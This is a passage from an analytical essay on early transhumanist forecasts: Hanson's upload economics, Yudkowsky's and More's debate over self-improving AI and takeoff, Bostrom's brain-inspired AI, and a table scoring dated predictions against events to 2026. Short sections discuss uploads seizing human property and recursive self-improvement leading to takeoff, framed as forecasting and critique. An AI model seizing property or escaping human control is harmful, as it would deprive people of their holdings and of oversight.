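Suppose an upload contract lawyer's upkeep costs $3,000, her loan payments are $5,000 and she wants another $4,000. She will agree to copies as long as contract lawyers earn at least $12,000. If they earn $100,000 at first, lenders will pay for one copy after another, and competition will push the wage down to $12,000. An upload who needs only $1,000 beyond his costs can then go on copying himself until the wage reaches $9,000, and her copies will no longer find work they are willing to do. Even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, a few willing ones can fill the whole trade, provided there are enough of them that they can't agree to keep wages high.

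Copies could also borrow money to learn a new trade, so wages would fall in professions that no upload had practiced. Hanson expected this to take longer, because people learn most jobs by working alongside others. Copies of one person might also think too much alike for creative work. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so he expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

Total wealth would still rise. In a footnote, Hanson mentions a standard model in which output is a product of powers of labor and other capital. With the common textbook exponents of two thirds for labor and one third for capital, 1,000 times as much labor produces 100 times as much output. Each worker earns a tenth of the old wage, while each unit of capital earns 100 times as much. Someone who used to receive $60,000 in wages and $2,000 from shares could get $6,000 and $200,000. Someone without shares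 would get only the $6,000. These figures hold capital fixed and ignore the cost of the uploads' hardware, so they show only the direction of the change. Because wages would fall while returns on capital rose, Hanson advised his readers to diversify their assets and look for ways to exchange part of their future wages for other investments.

### Seven-millimeter people

Uploads could run much faster than people, but a fast mind would find a full-sized body sluggish, so Hanson suggested smaller bodies. A human shape 7 millimeters tall is about 260 times shorter than a person and can move about 260 times as fast. He assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second at normal speed, and that engineers could build the molecular-scale mechanical computers that Drexler had described. The computer would then fit inside the skull, keep up with the body and use about 16 watts. Such uploads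 would glow in air, or might live under water to keep cool. To feel at home, they might want an artificial sun that rose every five and a half minutes.

This picture of tiny uploads depends heavily on how much computing power an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that even a spiking-network emulation needs a thousand times as much as the picture assumes. With the same technology, that would take 16 kilowatts, and each square centimeter of the little body would have to give off roughly ten times as much heat as a square centimeter of the sun's surface. The economic argument requires only that uploads cost less than human workers, not that they be small or fast.

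### How copying would select for values

Hanson argued that natural selection has had little recent influence on human values because the world changes faster than generations pass. He mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. A minority like this might dominate the population, but only after many generations.

Uploads would not need to wait for offspring to grow up and learn a profession, because a copy starts as an adult with one. A copy also inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits its parents'. Suppose that one upload's copies double in number every month and another's every two months. After two years, the first group will be about 4,000 times as large as the second. The typical values of the population can therefore change even if no individual's values do.

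Hanson expected selection to favor several attitudes:

- Uploads would value life even when it was hard or short, because those who didn't would refuse copies at low wages.
- They would copy themselves when it paid. Uploads who were shy about copying would lose ground, while those who simply liked having many copies would multiply at first and then run out of money.
- They would accept that individual copies often end. Suppose that one venture in ten earns 20 times its cost, while the other nine copies go broke and lose their hardware. A lineage that sends out many copies doubles its money on average, but uploads who dread such an ending will not try. Hanson thought successful uploads would regard it as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.
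- They would have little interest in raising children, because copying a trained adult is cheaper. He thought this might be the hardest change to make.

Uploads would give up comforts that did not make them productive enough to cover the cost. They would keep leisure that did, so they would not become as poor as possible. Investors could speed up the process by lending to the most suitable people from the start. Once the most extreme of the original volunteers had taken over, further change would depend on how far their values could shift with age or hardship.

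The argument is strong because it assumes only that people differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that money goes to the copies that earn the most. It does not require anyone to want the outcome. The list of favored attitudes is less certain, because it assumes that uploads decide whether to be copied.

### Who would control the copying

Hanson expected many voters to want a ban on uploads. He advised governments to accept uploads instead, or at worst to tax them and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. If one country banned uploads, they would appear in another country or in secret. Meanwhile computers would keep improving, so the first uploads would be faster and cheaper to copy when they arrived. Copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete, and the transition would be more sudden. He also advised against segregating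 uploads or treating them as property, because revolts are more common among groups who live apart from the rest of society.

The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In an e-mail debate (Hanson and Hughes 2006), he argued for a guaranteed basic income and strong regulation to slow the transition. Hanson replied that he was making a forecast, and that only "Draconian" limits on the number of uploads could keep their wages well above the cost of making them. He also asked who the deserving poor would be, since a tax on uploads would take from individuals who earned very little and give to humans who had much more, although a successful upload's copies might be rich as a group.

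Hanson's reply shows that high wages and unlimited copying are incompatible, but not that governments would have to allow unlimited copying. A secret computer running a few thousand uploaded lawyers would leave most human lawyers in work. To bring down wages everywhere, uploads would need enormous amounts of hardware and electricity and millions of customers, which are difficult to hide. Hanson (2016) later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is his short name for an emulation). There he granted that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, but thought that the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. His predictions are best read as describing what competition would do if governments did not stop it.

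In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book of their 2008 blog debate, guest contributor Carl Shulman expected governments to intervene. He thought they were less likely to leave uploads to private companies than to let citizens own nuclear missiles. A state might scan only people it trusted, test copies of them exhaustively and regularly restore the other copies from saved versions, so that their values never had time to change. Hanson answered that companies would choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty, and that even twins and fellow ideologues quarrel. Restoring an old version also erases whatever the worker has learned since. A state with no competitors could accept that loss, but a company would often fall behind.

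Private owners could also change the direction of selection. Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib (2016), asked why they would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. He also thought owners would use pain as a threat, since a slave cannot resign. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries rarely find pain useful, but Caplan pointed out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson considers slavery possible but not very profitable. If free uploads already work for little more than the cost of their hardware, an owner gains almost nothing by not paying them. This is a good reason to expect similar wages with or without slavery, but not similar values, because free uploads have to find their lives worth living before they agree to more copies, and an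 owner can ignore that condition.

The same selection affects how safe ordinary humans would be. Hanson hoped that they would live on their investments like today's retirees, who are not robbed because everyone relies on the same laws. Caplan objected that fast uploads would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he put the chance of a seizure within a year at about 40 per cent, which implies about a hundred generations. But Caplan expected uploads to be docile and pose no serious threat. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the people who pay for copies prefer obedience or initiative.

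### Whether uploads would still find work

Yudkowsky doubted that uploads could become cheap before AI arrived. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost of the first emulations by several orders of magnitude while checking that the emulations stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could do this without understanding the software well enough to write an AI. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed. His answer is sound for the early savings, because engineers can leave out unnecessary chemistry without a theory of thought. It becomes weaker as the shortcuts reach the parts of the brain that do the thinking. Partial models of those parts might also be useful to AI developers long before anyone had a complete upload.

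Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex, that this assumption relied on informal conversations in which AI experts estimated that their fields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years. At 5 per cent every twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside much larger surveys of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, while accepting a few enthusiasts' dates for emulation.

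By late 2026, AI had undercut this premise. Alpöge had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, while nobody had made a worm emulation that remembered the worm's training. Mathematics was one of the trades Hanson had assigned to the first uploads. His assumption about hardware held up better, since researchers could already run simplified networks nearly the size of a human brain. AI progress has not tested his third assumption, that models of small units are enough to reproduce a mind.

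In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, written after the book, Hanson defended his scenario against the possibility that AI would come first. He argued that people lose jobs to software largely because brains are stuck with old biological hardware, so emulations, which would run on the same computers as AI, would take many of those jobs back. He expected brains to remain better at some tasks for a long time, because evolution integrated their abilities more closely than programmers integrate the modules of ordinary software. In the book he had given the scenario at least a 5 per cent chance of being a useful guide, and in the post he raised this to 80 per cent.

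That defense requires many jobs in which an emulation is better or cheaper than AI. Hanson thought such jobs would last because AI would improve gradually, through many specialized tools, and he considered it "crazy" to expect one team to invent a general system that overtook everything else. As Hanson expected, no single team has done so, but several companies now sell general systems that do many kinds of skilled work, so uploads would not have a secure place in the labor market.

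Hanson's economics holds up better than his order of events when AI replaces uploads in his scenario. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) separated the predictions that apply to any machine worker from those that require a copied person. Fast growth and falling wages require only machines that can do most human jobs and that factories can produce quickly, while the predictions about love affairs, gossip and loyalty to one's own copies require emulation. The wage formula becomes simpler with AI because m drops out for a program that has no wants.

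In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen disputes the conclusion for human workers. He expects many jobs to still require people and thinks comparative advantage will prevent mass unemployment. Comparative advantage does leave people with work when computers are scarce, because employers gain more by reserving the machines for what they do best. But it does not guarantee a wage people can live on, and Hanson is predicting what happens once hardware is cheap enough for computers to fill the remaining jobs too.

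If uploads arrive after capable AI, the same formula limits how many uploads people will pay for. An upload cannot charge more than an AI that does the same work equally well, so lenders will not finance a copy that costs more to run. People might still use their own money to copy themselves for company or safety. Selection would then favor wealthy people who like having copies, the group that Hanson expected competition to eliminate.

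## The argument that standalone AI would come first

Hanson's scenario requires AI to be so hard that people can copy a mind before they can program one. Yudkowsky first advocated enhancement but came to expect the opposite of Hanson's scenario. In 1996 he proposed brain surgery to produce specialists, and warned in Algernon's Law that simple enhancements have hidden drawbacks. By September 1998 he expected the singularity to come from AI. He told Finney that enhanced people might still contribute, but only as "a few Specialists writing the Last Lines of Code".

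Yudkowsky worked out his reasons while writing for Hanson's 1998 colloquium on Vinge, where Max More had argued that an AI of human ability would not quickly become much more intelligent. Yudkowsky tried to answer by listing the relevant properties of a seed AI, and realized that the list needed its own page. On September 7 he announced the half-finished page, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in *SITE*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list (Yudkowsky, 1998). He later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. But he got the order of arrival right, so it is still worth examining whether his early arguments were good.

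### One stage or two

In his reply to Finney, Yudkowsky described enhancement as a two-stage cycle in which technology makes people more intelligent and those people then have to develop better technology. An AI that rewrites its own program needs only one stage, because the AI is itself the technology being improved.

The length of an improvement cycle can matter a great deal. Suppose that a program makes itself 1 per cent more capable every month. After 25 years, or 300 cycles, it would be about twenty times as capable as when it started (1.01³⁰⁰ ≈ 20). People who enhance their children get only one cycle in that time, so that single step would have to multiply ability by about twenty to keep up.

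The example depends on the gains staying at 1 per cent. If each month's gain is a hundredth smaller than the one before, the program is only 2.6 times as capable after 25 years, and it levels off at about 2.7. Short cycles give an AI many more chances to improve, but they don't determine how much it gains from each one.

A human generation is the right comparison for genetic selection and for Yudkowsky's surgical methods, which he said needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective, but not for tools that adults use. A programmer can use a better editor the day after somebody writes it, so that cycle is fast. But too little of each gain goes back into better thinking, the same weakness Yudkowsky later saw in Engelbart's project.

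The point about lead time has held up well. Language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to proving a famous conjecture in less than ten years, and a child enhanced at the start of that period would still be in elementary school.

### What a computer would add to human ability

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) also argued that it is misleading to call an AI with every human ability "human-equivalent", because it would also have the abilities of a computer, and the two sets of abilities would reinforce each other.

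He imagined combining Kasparov and Deep Blue in a single mind. This Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, go blank for a fraction of a second while the machine part examined a million moves, and then know the answer. If the two parts were more closely integrated, each position he considered would already include the results of a search, and the dozen he consciously examined could be the most plausible ones five moves ahead. The freestyle chess teams of 2005 had to do this slowly, by comparing several programs' evaluations on a screen.

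Yudkowsky thought the advantage would be greatest in programming. People can rotate a shape in their heads without knowing any geometry because they have a visual cortex. They have no comparable brain region for software, so they write it like a blind person painting a picture. An AI's designers could supply one, which he called a "codic cortex". The AI would then perceive code directly as it wrote and ran it, and would find mistakes easily. Since the AI is made of code, it would be especially good at improving itself.

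AI systems did become fast and capable programmers, without anyone building them a codic cortex. They learned by training on enormous amounts of human-written code, in the same programming languages that Yudkowsky expected an AI to do without. Their programming skill also gives them less access to their own minds than he assumed, because a trained network's abilities lie in billions of numbers adjusted during training, not in a program that anyone can read. An AI can rewrite the software that trains it, but understanding those numbers is a research problem for the AI as much as for its makers.

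### Where self-improvement might stall

More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead to much greater intelligence. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone much smarter. A machine might think faster than a person, but a community of people can keep up by dividing the work. He thought extra speed would make little difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

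Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised and repeatedly conceded that More could be right. His answer was a model with three quantities:

- Intelligence is what the AI can do, including how well it can program.
- Power is the computing hardware available to it.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power.

A more intelligent AI can optimize its own code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore even more intelligent. Its computing power changes more slowly, staying roughly constant at first, growing over months as manufacturers improve their chips, and increasing sharply only when the AI can design better hardware itself.

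An AI's growth stalls when extra intelligence no longer brings much extra efficiency, because each gain then leads to a smaller one. Yudkowsky called such an AI "bottlenecked". Growth continues if each gain leads to another at least as large, and he called the level at which this begins the "Transcend Point".

His later comparison with a nuclear chain reaction uses the same arithmetic, except that here the ratio between one gain and the next can change as the AI becomes more intelligent. An AI could therefore stall at one level of intelligence but take off from a slightly higher one. It might cross that gap by searching ten times as long each time, which would have much the same effect as ten times the power.

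Yudkowsky expected the main obstacle to be architecture, the way an AI's parts fit together. Eurisko could improve its rules but could not give itself new kinds of ability. An AI that understood its own architecture could do that, or write a better AI from scratch. He guessed that an AI would get stuck on this obstacle while still below human level, then overcome it and pass human level quickly, without pausing there.

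He also offered an argument for More's side that More had not used. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, perhaps because every mind runs into an obstacle at that level. Algernon's Law makes this more plausible, because it implies that evolution had already found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain is wired by genes and growing cells, without any understanding of its architecture, so the place where that process stopped is poor evidence about where a mind that redesigns itself would stop. This is a good reply, but he was less convincing when he claimed that a few more neurons in the right place easily make a person smarter, because he admitted that he was relying on evidence he had personally witnessed and could not formally prove the claim.

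In this model, a badly written seed AI could lead to a more sudden takeoff than a well-written one. If the first seed AI is badly written, it might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to work at all. Once it became as efficient as a brain, its existing abilities would need only 1 per cent of its hardware, leaving the rest free for growth. A well-written AI might need only a tenth of a brain's power and have no hardware to spare. It could remain at human level for years until better chips arrived, though Yudkowsky thought this could last ten years at most.

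By late 2026, no AI had stalled below human level and then suddenly passed it. Companies released a long series of systems, each better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there was no single moment when AI reached human level. This unevenness also makes the model hard to apply, because the model treats intelligence as one quantity. A system that is superhuman at chess and useless at everything else has no definite place on a single scale.

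### Other doubts at the colloquium

In the same thread as the reply to Finney, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's analysis rested on assumptions too unusual for it to represent Vinge's view. He also argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get better at it. Average IQ scores had risen greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers far more productive, yet chips were not improving any faster.

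That is evidence of diminishing returns, and the chip example comes from the kind of research an AI would have to do. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers could also grow very quickly, because the supply of human engineers could never grow that fast.

Alexander Chislenko, another participant, doubted that better hardware alone would produce better AI. If programmers can imitate a small insect today, he argued, a million times as much computing power will only let them imitate many insects at very high speed. Anything better would require new design methods, which slow humans would have to invent unless the methods could evolve automatically.

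Max More disagreed with Yudkowsky about both the route and the speed. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines. He expected a surge rather than a singularity, because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organizations.

In a September 1998 message restating his basic claim, Vinge ranked a standalone AI that improves itself as less likely than four other possibilities, though he admitted that it was foolish to bet. He put a very sudden takeoff among large numbers of small networked devices first. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with Stock's Metaman.

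Vinge felt strong emotional sympathy with Yudkowsky's contribution and took this as a reason for caution. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was good and practically inevitable, and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies have made the same two claims, true or not.

In his reply to More, he suggested watching how people created software. If they kept treating it as engineering, with predictable methods, he would bet that they would fail because of the complexity. If they began to use unpredictable, biological methods on very powerful hardware, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals. He added that people had trusted their lives to unpredictable animals before, citing Lassie.

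This was the most accurate forecast in the exchange. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after learning from more than a million labeled photographs. Over the next few years, most AI researchers turned to large trained networks. The makers of these networks set up the learning process but do not specify what the networks learn.

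### Bostrom's plan to learn from the brain

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had also argued that researchers could build AI by copying the principles brains use to learn, instead of writing a mind by hand. Unlike uploading, this would not require copying a particular brain.

Bostrom began by estimating the computing power of the human brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry signals 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits per signal, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second in total. Moravec's 1997 estimate, scaled up from the retina, was only 10¹⁴. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so Bostrom expected the necessary hardware within the first quarter of the 21st century and possibly within a few years.

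He used the same figures to answer people who pointed to AI's disappointing record. He quoted Moravec's explanation that computers had become much cheaper but researchers' budgets had shrunk just as fast. Researchers used $10 million machines in the 1960s and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s, so for decades most of them had worked with about as much computing power as an insect's brain.

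A machine that learned like a child would also need sensory input, the brain's learning rules and a suitable initial structure. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could provide the input, and Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. The initial structure was the most serious uncertainty. If every mental ability depended on its own complicated inherited wiring, researchers would have to discover all of that wiring before they could build a comparable machine.

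Bostrom gave several reasons to think that they would not:

- Researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features.
- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.
- Young brains can often compensate for large injuries to the cortex, because other areas take over the lost functions.
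- The cortex has much the same structure in different regions and even in different species.
- Humans became much more intelligent than other animals over a fairly short period, which left evolution little time to add many specialized circuits.

He concluded that the cortex is mostly a general-purpose learner. He also made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience could supply the missing principles in about fifteen years, by 2012.

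Bostrom was right that a fairly general network could learn most of what it needed from data, and on this point his prediction was much closer than Yudkowsky's to what later happened. But AI researchers found most of their methods through mathematics and trial and error, without waiting for neuroscience to explain the brain.

They also relied on backpropagation, a method that Bostrom doubted. It measures how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He also did not see who would supply the correct answer for every output, except in narrow tasks. Faster chips, more data and better network designs overcame the scaling problem. Language models don't need anyone to supply the answers because they learn by predicting the next piece of a text,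 which the text already contains.

He also argued that the makers of an AI can copy its trained connections into another machine and get the same performance immediately, whereas a brilliant person can pass on a skill only by teaching it. This applies directly to present systems. None of the enhancements on Vinge's list would let people copy skills this way. Uploads would, but nobody has made one.

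### The race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) turned his forecast into a plan of action. His main reason for hurrying was nanotechnology, which he expected governments and other groups to develop into weapons as fast as they could. He thought the resulting war might kill everyone.

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would appear at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first, to find out which could arrive before the weapons. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. That made AI ten years too late, but money and effort might close the gap. Uploading was thirty years too late and harder to accelerate, so it could not arrive in time. He set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005, but presented these dates as deadlines, not predictions.

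His estimates put some kinds of human enhancement no later than AI. He expected adults whose brains had been altered to make them more rational by 2015, and headbands linking the mind to a computer by 2020. The case for AI over enhancement therefore depended on how much people could speed up AI development.

Yudkowsky considered attaching nanotechnological devices to neurons as an emergency measure to increase the brain's power. But devices that work safely inside a living body are much harder to make than nanotechnological weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. The only enhancement he thought practical at once was letting people watch images of their own brain activity, in the hope that they would learn to recognize and stop their rationalizations.

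He chose between actions by asking how each would change the probabilities of good and bad futures. In one of his examples, the first action leads to a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a singularity, and the second to 20 and 45 per cent. The second action lowers the chance of war by 10 percentage points and the chance of a singularity by 5, so it is the better choice if the war would be more than half as bad as the singularity would be good.

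Yudkowsky used this reasoning against people who wanted the singularity to come through uploading. He argued that even if minds that began as humans were likely to be nicer, sabotaging AI research would make both kinds of singularity less likely and a war more likely. He wrote that people could not risk being "picky, at all" about which kind they got.

The conclusion depends on the deadline, and Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to visualize the stages by which nanotechnology would lead to disaster. Nobody had built nanotechnological weapons by late 2026, sixteen years after his preferred estimate, so a slower and more careful route would not have missed the deadline. Yudkowsky also counted almost any singularity as a success, so the possibility that the AI itself would be dangerous could hardly affect his choice.

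His economic argument was much better. He proposed that AI begin as a tool for programmers. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so an AI that made software cheaper would attract customers and investors long before it resembled a mind. Bostrom likewise expected large profits at every step toward superintelligence, strong military interest, and no natural stopping point.

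AI companies paid for much of their growth by selling imperfect systems, including programming assistants. Human enhancement is hard to fund this way. A chatbot that makes mistakes can still be useful to millions of people, but few healthy people would pay for brain surgery that only sometimes works. Implants also need clinical trials, and many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

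### An AI that nobody wrote by hand

The plan was least successful in its account of how to build the AI. Yudkowsky thought that a mind would need a tremendous amount of brilliant, original programming, and he rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough. The work seemed too great for any one organization, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core program openly, as they had developed the Linux operating system. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he decided that a private team might manage with fewer resources, but he still expected the team to design a seed AI.

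Large trained networks are much closer to the idea he rejected. The procedures for training them are short compared with the abilities they produce, and most of the money goes to hardware and data. Programmers still do much difficult work on the systems around the network, but they do not write knowledge of chess or French into it.

This changes his argument about cycles. A trained network ordinarily helps to write code and run experiments rather than rewriting its own program, and the company then trains a successor on thousands of chips. This cycle also has two stages, but AI still goes through it much faster than people can enhance their children, because a training run takes months and the new model can start work as soon as training ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research.

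The longer cycle includes some of the delays More and Hanson expected. Experiments take time, factories have to make the chips, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. But More also thought that millions of fast, human-level minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, though not a sudden break with the past. If such a mind is a trained network, the company that made it can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

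## The dated forecasts compared with events up to 2026

By 2000, forecasters had given a year for almost every route, and many of those years have now passed. The forecasts' measured accuracy depends a good deal on who scores them. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil rated 89 of his own 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, a success rate of 94 per cent. Outside volunteers found his 2009 predictions about evenly divided between right and wrong. When 34 volunteers judged 105 of his statements about 2019, half of their verdicts were "false" and 12 per cent were "true".

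### The scoring rule

The table below uses four scores:

- A forecast is met if the thing existed by the end of the stated year, on the scale the forecaster described.
- It is partly met if a working version existed in time but lacked an important part or reached far fewer people.
- It is missed if the year has passed and neither of these is true.
- It is not yet due if the year, or the last year of a range, is 2027 or later, however good or bad the prospects look.

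Each forecast is judged here by the forecaster's own definitions and figures. This choice affects the verdict on Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2019. In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) put the brain at about 20,000 trillion calculations per second. A graphics card that cost roughly $1,000 in 2019 performed about 13 trillion, so it was more than a thousand times too slow. The same card would have been fast enough by Moravec's lowest estimate of the brain's power, 10 trillion.

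Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making that promise for thirty years, he added, more specifically, that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The score in the table is for this second forecast. Vinge also quoted Good's 1965 forecast that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

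Bostrom outlined a case for superhuman AI by 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he put the probability below 50 per cent, so the table includes only his dates for hardware and neuroscience. The other entries come from Yudkowsky's list from 2000, Merkle and Stock, and Kurzweil. Some of Kurzweil's forecasts appear in Kurzweil (2000), in *Merging Human and Machine*, and others in *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book.

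| Forecast | Forecaster | Due | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good | 2000 | Missed | None existed |
| Superhuman intelligence by any route | Vinge | 2005–2030 | Not yet due | AI is the only route close to it |
| Supercomputer with 10¹⁴ operations per second | Bostrom | 2004–2008 | Met | Reached in 2005 |
| Supercomputer with 10¹⁷ operations per second | Bostrom | 2015–2024 | Met | Reached in 2018 |
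| Enough neuroscience to build AI on the brain's principles | Bostrom | 2012 | Missed | AI developed mostly without it |
| $1,000 computer equal to a brain | Kurzweil | 2019 | Missed | Over a thousand times too slow |
| AI that improves itself beyond human level | Yudkowsky | 2020 | Missed | Language models still made elementary mistakes |
| Computers routinely pass credible Turing tests | Kurzweil | 2029 | Not yet due | Already happening in short tests |
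| Telephone that translates in the speaker's own voice | Kurzweil, in The Christian Science Monitor | 2009 | Missed | On sale in 2025 |
| Pocket reading machines for blind people, computer-controlled braces for paraplegics | Kurzweil | 2009 | Partly met | Reader on sale, braces experimental |
| Paraplegics routinely walk and climb stairs with nerve stimulation and exoskeletons | Kurzweil | 2019 | Partly met | Worked for small numbers of people |
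| Headbands that link mind and computer to raise intelligence | Yudkowsky | 2020 | Missed | Headbands read scalp signals but do not raise intelligence |
| Implants for better memory and reasoning come onto the market | Kurzweil | 2029 | Not yet due | Trials are only for patients |
| Safe artificial chromosome, tested in mice and primates | Stock | 2008 | Partly met | Worked in mice, with no proof of safety for people |
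| Adults with brains altered for rationality | Yudkowsky | 2015 | Missed | Nobody has tried |
| People modified as children contribute to research | Yudkowsky | 2030 | Not yet due | No such children are growing up |
| Map of a whole human brain for under $1 billion | Merkle | 2009 | Missed | One cubic millimeter by 2025 |
| Technology to scan an entire human brain | Kurzweil, in The Christian Science Monitor | 2020–2025 | Missed | Far too slow and expensive |
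| Uploading | Yudkowsky | 2040 | Not yet due | No worm emulation with a worm's memories |

The dates of fourteen of the nineteen forecasts have passed. Only two of those fourteen came true, both about the speed of supercomputers. The speed of the fastest machine rose from 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second in 1997 to just over 10¹⁸ in 2022, doubling about every fifteen months, which is within the range of twelve to eighteen months that Bostrom had assumed.

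Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. The clock speeds of individual processors did stop rising quickly around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors to work side by side, and total computing power kept growing.

Two of the forecasts that are not yet due look hopeless. The first is that people modified in childhood will contribute to research in 2030, which would require them to be growing up now. According to the Christian Science Monitor's review, Kurzweil also predicted that most people would have implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and creativity. That would require several billion operations in three years.

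### Errors of date and errors of order

Kurzweil predicted the translating telephone correctly but too early. He expected it by 2009. In August 2025, sixteen years later, Google announced a phone that does roughly what he described, including for calls between English and Japanese.

Yudkowsky's AI date was also too early. The error is larger than it seems, because he assumed that progress would continue at its 2000 rate. Spending on AI rose enormously after 2012, yet the AI he described still did not exist in 2020. His nanotechnology estimate was worse. He first gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, and then moved the date for even odds to 2010.

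The order of his list was also wrong. He put nanotechnology and rationally re-engineered adults before AI, and headbands at the same time as AI, but AI is now ahead of all three. He was right to put AI ahead of modified children and uploads. If every date had slipped by ten or fifteen years, there would be some highly rational re-engineered adults in 2026 and not much AI.

Kurzweil's mistake about the order of events is more instructive, because he explained how he arrived at his dates. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, then every two, and by 1999 every year. Doubling every year gives about a thousandfold increase in ten years, so he expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing in 2019 and a thousand brains' worth in 2029. People would share in this growth through implants called "nanobots", microscopic robots in the brain's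 blood vessels that would eventually expand human memory a trillionfold.

Cheap computing helps AI directly. It helps implants much less, because they also need surgery, materials that last in living tissue and some knowledge of what to stimulate, none of which doubles in capability every year. Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 show the difference. He expected that by then machines would create significant knowledge with little or no human help, and that engineers would have perfected high-bandwidth pathways into the brain. As of 2026, the prediction about machines is close to coming true, but the pathways are still far from perfect.

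He also thought the most promising way to get the software for intelligence was to scan a brain and copy its design. Bostrom likewise expected neuroscience to supply the principles. Both expected an understanding of the brain to come before AI, but AI came first.

### AI in late 2026

AI advanced fastest in work that people can do at a computer. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Sixteen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and Rubinstein separately confirmed the proof. This was a much harder task, since Olympiad problems have known solutions and take talented teenagers an hour or two, while mathematicians had been unable to prove even the original Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

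Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted by text with a human and GPT-4.5 for five minutes mistook the model for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. A judge with an hour and some expertise would do better.

The research group METR measured how long skilled people need for programming tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. This time had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was roughly an hour in early 2025. At that rate, it would double three more times by late 2026, reaching a full working day.

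None of this amounts to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. No machine can do all of a plumber's or a nurse's job, for example. But AI has surpassed the best humans at some kinds of intellectual work, which no other route has done. No implant, drug or genetic change has given anyone an intellectual ability beyond the human range.

### Why the routes diverged

OpenAI released four generations of its GPT language models between 2018 and 2023. Neuralink, founded in 2016, operated on its first patient in January 2024. The difference in the number of users was even greater. ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release in 2022, while the long-term record of Utah arrays covers 14 people over twenty years. AI developers could therefore find a fault, fix it and test the repair many times while an implant team was still following up its first few patients.

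Part of that difference arises because brain implants need regulatory approval for human trials, whereas OpenAI needed no approval to release ChatGPT. The US Food and Drug Administration rejected Neuralink's first application for a human trial in 2022, partly out of concern that the implant's wires might move within the brain. It approved a trial in May 2023. The concern was reasonable, since most of the wires did slip in the first patient. Reviewers also weigh risk against medical benefit, so operating on a healthy person is hard to justify.

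Regulation explains much less of the slow progress on the remaining routes, such as emulation and stimulants, where the science itself was hard. No regulator prevents anyone from scanning a dead worm and emulating it. Many students take stimulants without waiting for a trial, and the drugs still do little for them.

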